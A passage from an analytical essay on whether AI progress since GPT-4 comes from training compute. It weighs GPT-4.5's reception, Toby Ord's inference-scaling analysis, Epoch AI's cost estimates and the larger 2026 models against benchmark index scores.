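GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, some by a wide margin. But the small reasoning model did far better than GPT-4.5 in mathematics and on SWE-bench, and GPT-4.5's input price was 30 times GPT-4o's. OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's only 57% to 63% of the time, depending on the kind of question.

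GPT-4.5 had a muted reception. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had said in its own technical paper that the model was not a "frontier model". Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) said pretraining had begun to bring diminishing returns. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, was more positive, writing in a post quoted in Fidelity's *OpenAI unveils new ChatGPT 4.5 model* that "everything is a little bit better and it's awesome", though the improvements were hard to point to.

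The footnote's reasoning predicts about this result, a small improvement everywhere, for a tenfold increase. One order of magnitude is 0.4 of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and 0.6 of the jump from GPT-3 to the best models of 2023. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a tenfold increase would lower GPT-4's loss by about 0.03 nats. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the ECI, 11.4 points above GPT-4, a gain nearly as large as GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo. People who called GPT-4.5 a disappointment were often judging it against reasoning models, which had raised expectations, or against its price.

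Still, GPT-4.5 is far from a clean test of scaling. OpenAI credits the improvement to new designs and training methods as well as compute and data, and nearly two years of other progress separate GPT-4.5 from GPT-4. A shortage of data may also have held it back. According to *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff said that compute was the main constraint up to GPT-4, but that data limited GPT-4.5 in some respects.

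In August 2025 Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. Companies had by then trained several models with much more compute than GPT-4, but he had seen no very large jump in capability. He also thought pretraining was bringing weaker returns than it used to.

His observation about jumps was reasonable, but he counted GPT-5 among the large training runs. Epoch AI later concluded that it had very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, so it is a poor example of the effect of scale. Greenblatt's forecast also looks too slow so far. He expected METR's time horizon to double about every 170 days, but in October 2026 Todd put the doubling time at four months.

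### Reasoning models and inference compute

Reasoning models changed where the gains came from. They are trained with more reinforcement learning, and they also spend more inference compute (compute used to run a model) on each answer. If the best ECI score had kept rising by 6 points a year after GPT-4, it would have been about 148 in November 2026 instead of 174. More than half of the 48-point gain since GPT-4 is therefore beyond the old trend, and much of that excess probably comes from reasoning.

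The footnote counts training compute, which includes reinforcement learning but not inference, so it matters how much of the gain came from better models and how much from longer answers. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate the two using a pair of Anthropic models. He assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reasoning model, was built from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

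Ord plotted the reasoning model's scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote and found a straight line. He then used the line to estimate what the model would have scored if it had written only as many tokens as the older model. He credited any advantage at equal length to reinforcement learning and the rest to longer answers.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
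|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Practice questions for the AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longest answers took 30 times as many tokens. The customer pays for those tokens with every answer, whereas a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its users. Ord concluded that further progress of this kind would become very expensive. He also estimated that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute.

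The effects of training and longer answers overlap more than the percentages imply. Without reinforcement learning, the older model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens, so the gain from longer answers is partly due to the training. The data also cover only one pair of models, from the early days of reasoning models.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's analysis but disputes that the costs will last. It estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. Eight months later GPT-5.2 reached the same score with 5 million, at about a third of the cost. Consistent with this pattern, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. Epoch AI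 also doubts the 10,000x figure, which Ord read mainly from an OpenAI chart with no numbers on its horizontal axis.

Greenblatt raised a different objection in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. A model may use more compute because it is doing a larger task. If it spends $1 on a task that takes a person one hour and $8 on one that takes eight hours, its cost relative to a person's hasn't changed, and this kind of progress can continue. But if it spends $8 on the one-hour task, it gets closer to the point where hiring a person is cheaper. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 came from doing larger tasks, but he illustrated this with invented data and did not measure how much did.

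Both sides can be right about different models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models, while the price of reaching any given score fell very fast. A record-setting model is expensive when it appears, but its score is cheap to match a year or two later. Ord's narrower point, that part of the recent gain came from compute Anthropic didn't count, matters most for the footnote.

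### The larger models of 2026

Companies returned to bigger base models in 2026. In March, documents that Anthropic had accidentally exposed described Claude Mythos as larger and more expensive than Opus, which had been its biggest model line. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI #162*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford guessed that Mythos had a larger pretraining run than earlier models but similar post-training. If so, it would be a good test of the effect of size. He added that nobody yet knew how much the extra pretraining would help.

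In Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described "Spud", a model the company was preparing, as "a new pre-train" that would solve much harder problems. He also described "big model smell", the impression that a larger model understands what the user wants with less explanation. Karpathy reacted similarly to GPT-4.5. This may be a real benefit that benchmarks miss, but Brockman was promoting a model his company planned to sell.

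The best score on the index rose at about the usual pace that spring, from 158.6 in March to 162.5 in June. However, the index may not reflect Mythos, which Anthropic had released only to around 50 partners and which is not among the record holders on Epoch AI's list. GPT-6 Astra is stronger evidence that size matters. It came from OpenAI's largest training run and scored about 8 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released two months before.

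### Compute and everything else

Comparing OpenAI's models with one another at least keeps the developer the same:

| Step | Training compute | Gain in ECI | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | About 10x | 11 points | 23 months |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | Probably less | 12 points | 5 months |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | More, by an unpublished factor | 19 points | 13 months |

The score rose slightly more from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 than from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and in about a quarter of the time. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so growth in training compute probably didn't directly cause that gain. But Astra's gain came with a much larger training run, and the table can't show how much of it OpenAI would have achieved by improving a model of GPT-5's size.

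Those who think computing power drives AI progress can fairly reply that the new methods also depend on it. Reinforcement learning, long answers and the experiments behind both use enormous numbers of chips, and reasoning works better on a strong base model. However, this is a different claim from the one in the footnote, which was about training compute.

A company could largely settle the matter by repeating Brown and colleagues' comparison of model sizes, giving each model the same reinforcement learning and the same answer length. No leading company has published such a comparison for its 2026 models. The rapid progress since 2023 therefore matches the result Anthropic forecast, but it is much weaker evidence for Anthropic's explanation of the cause.
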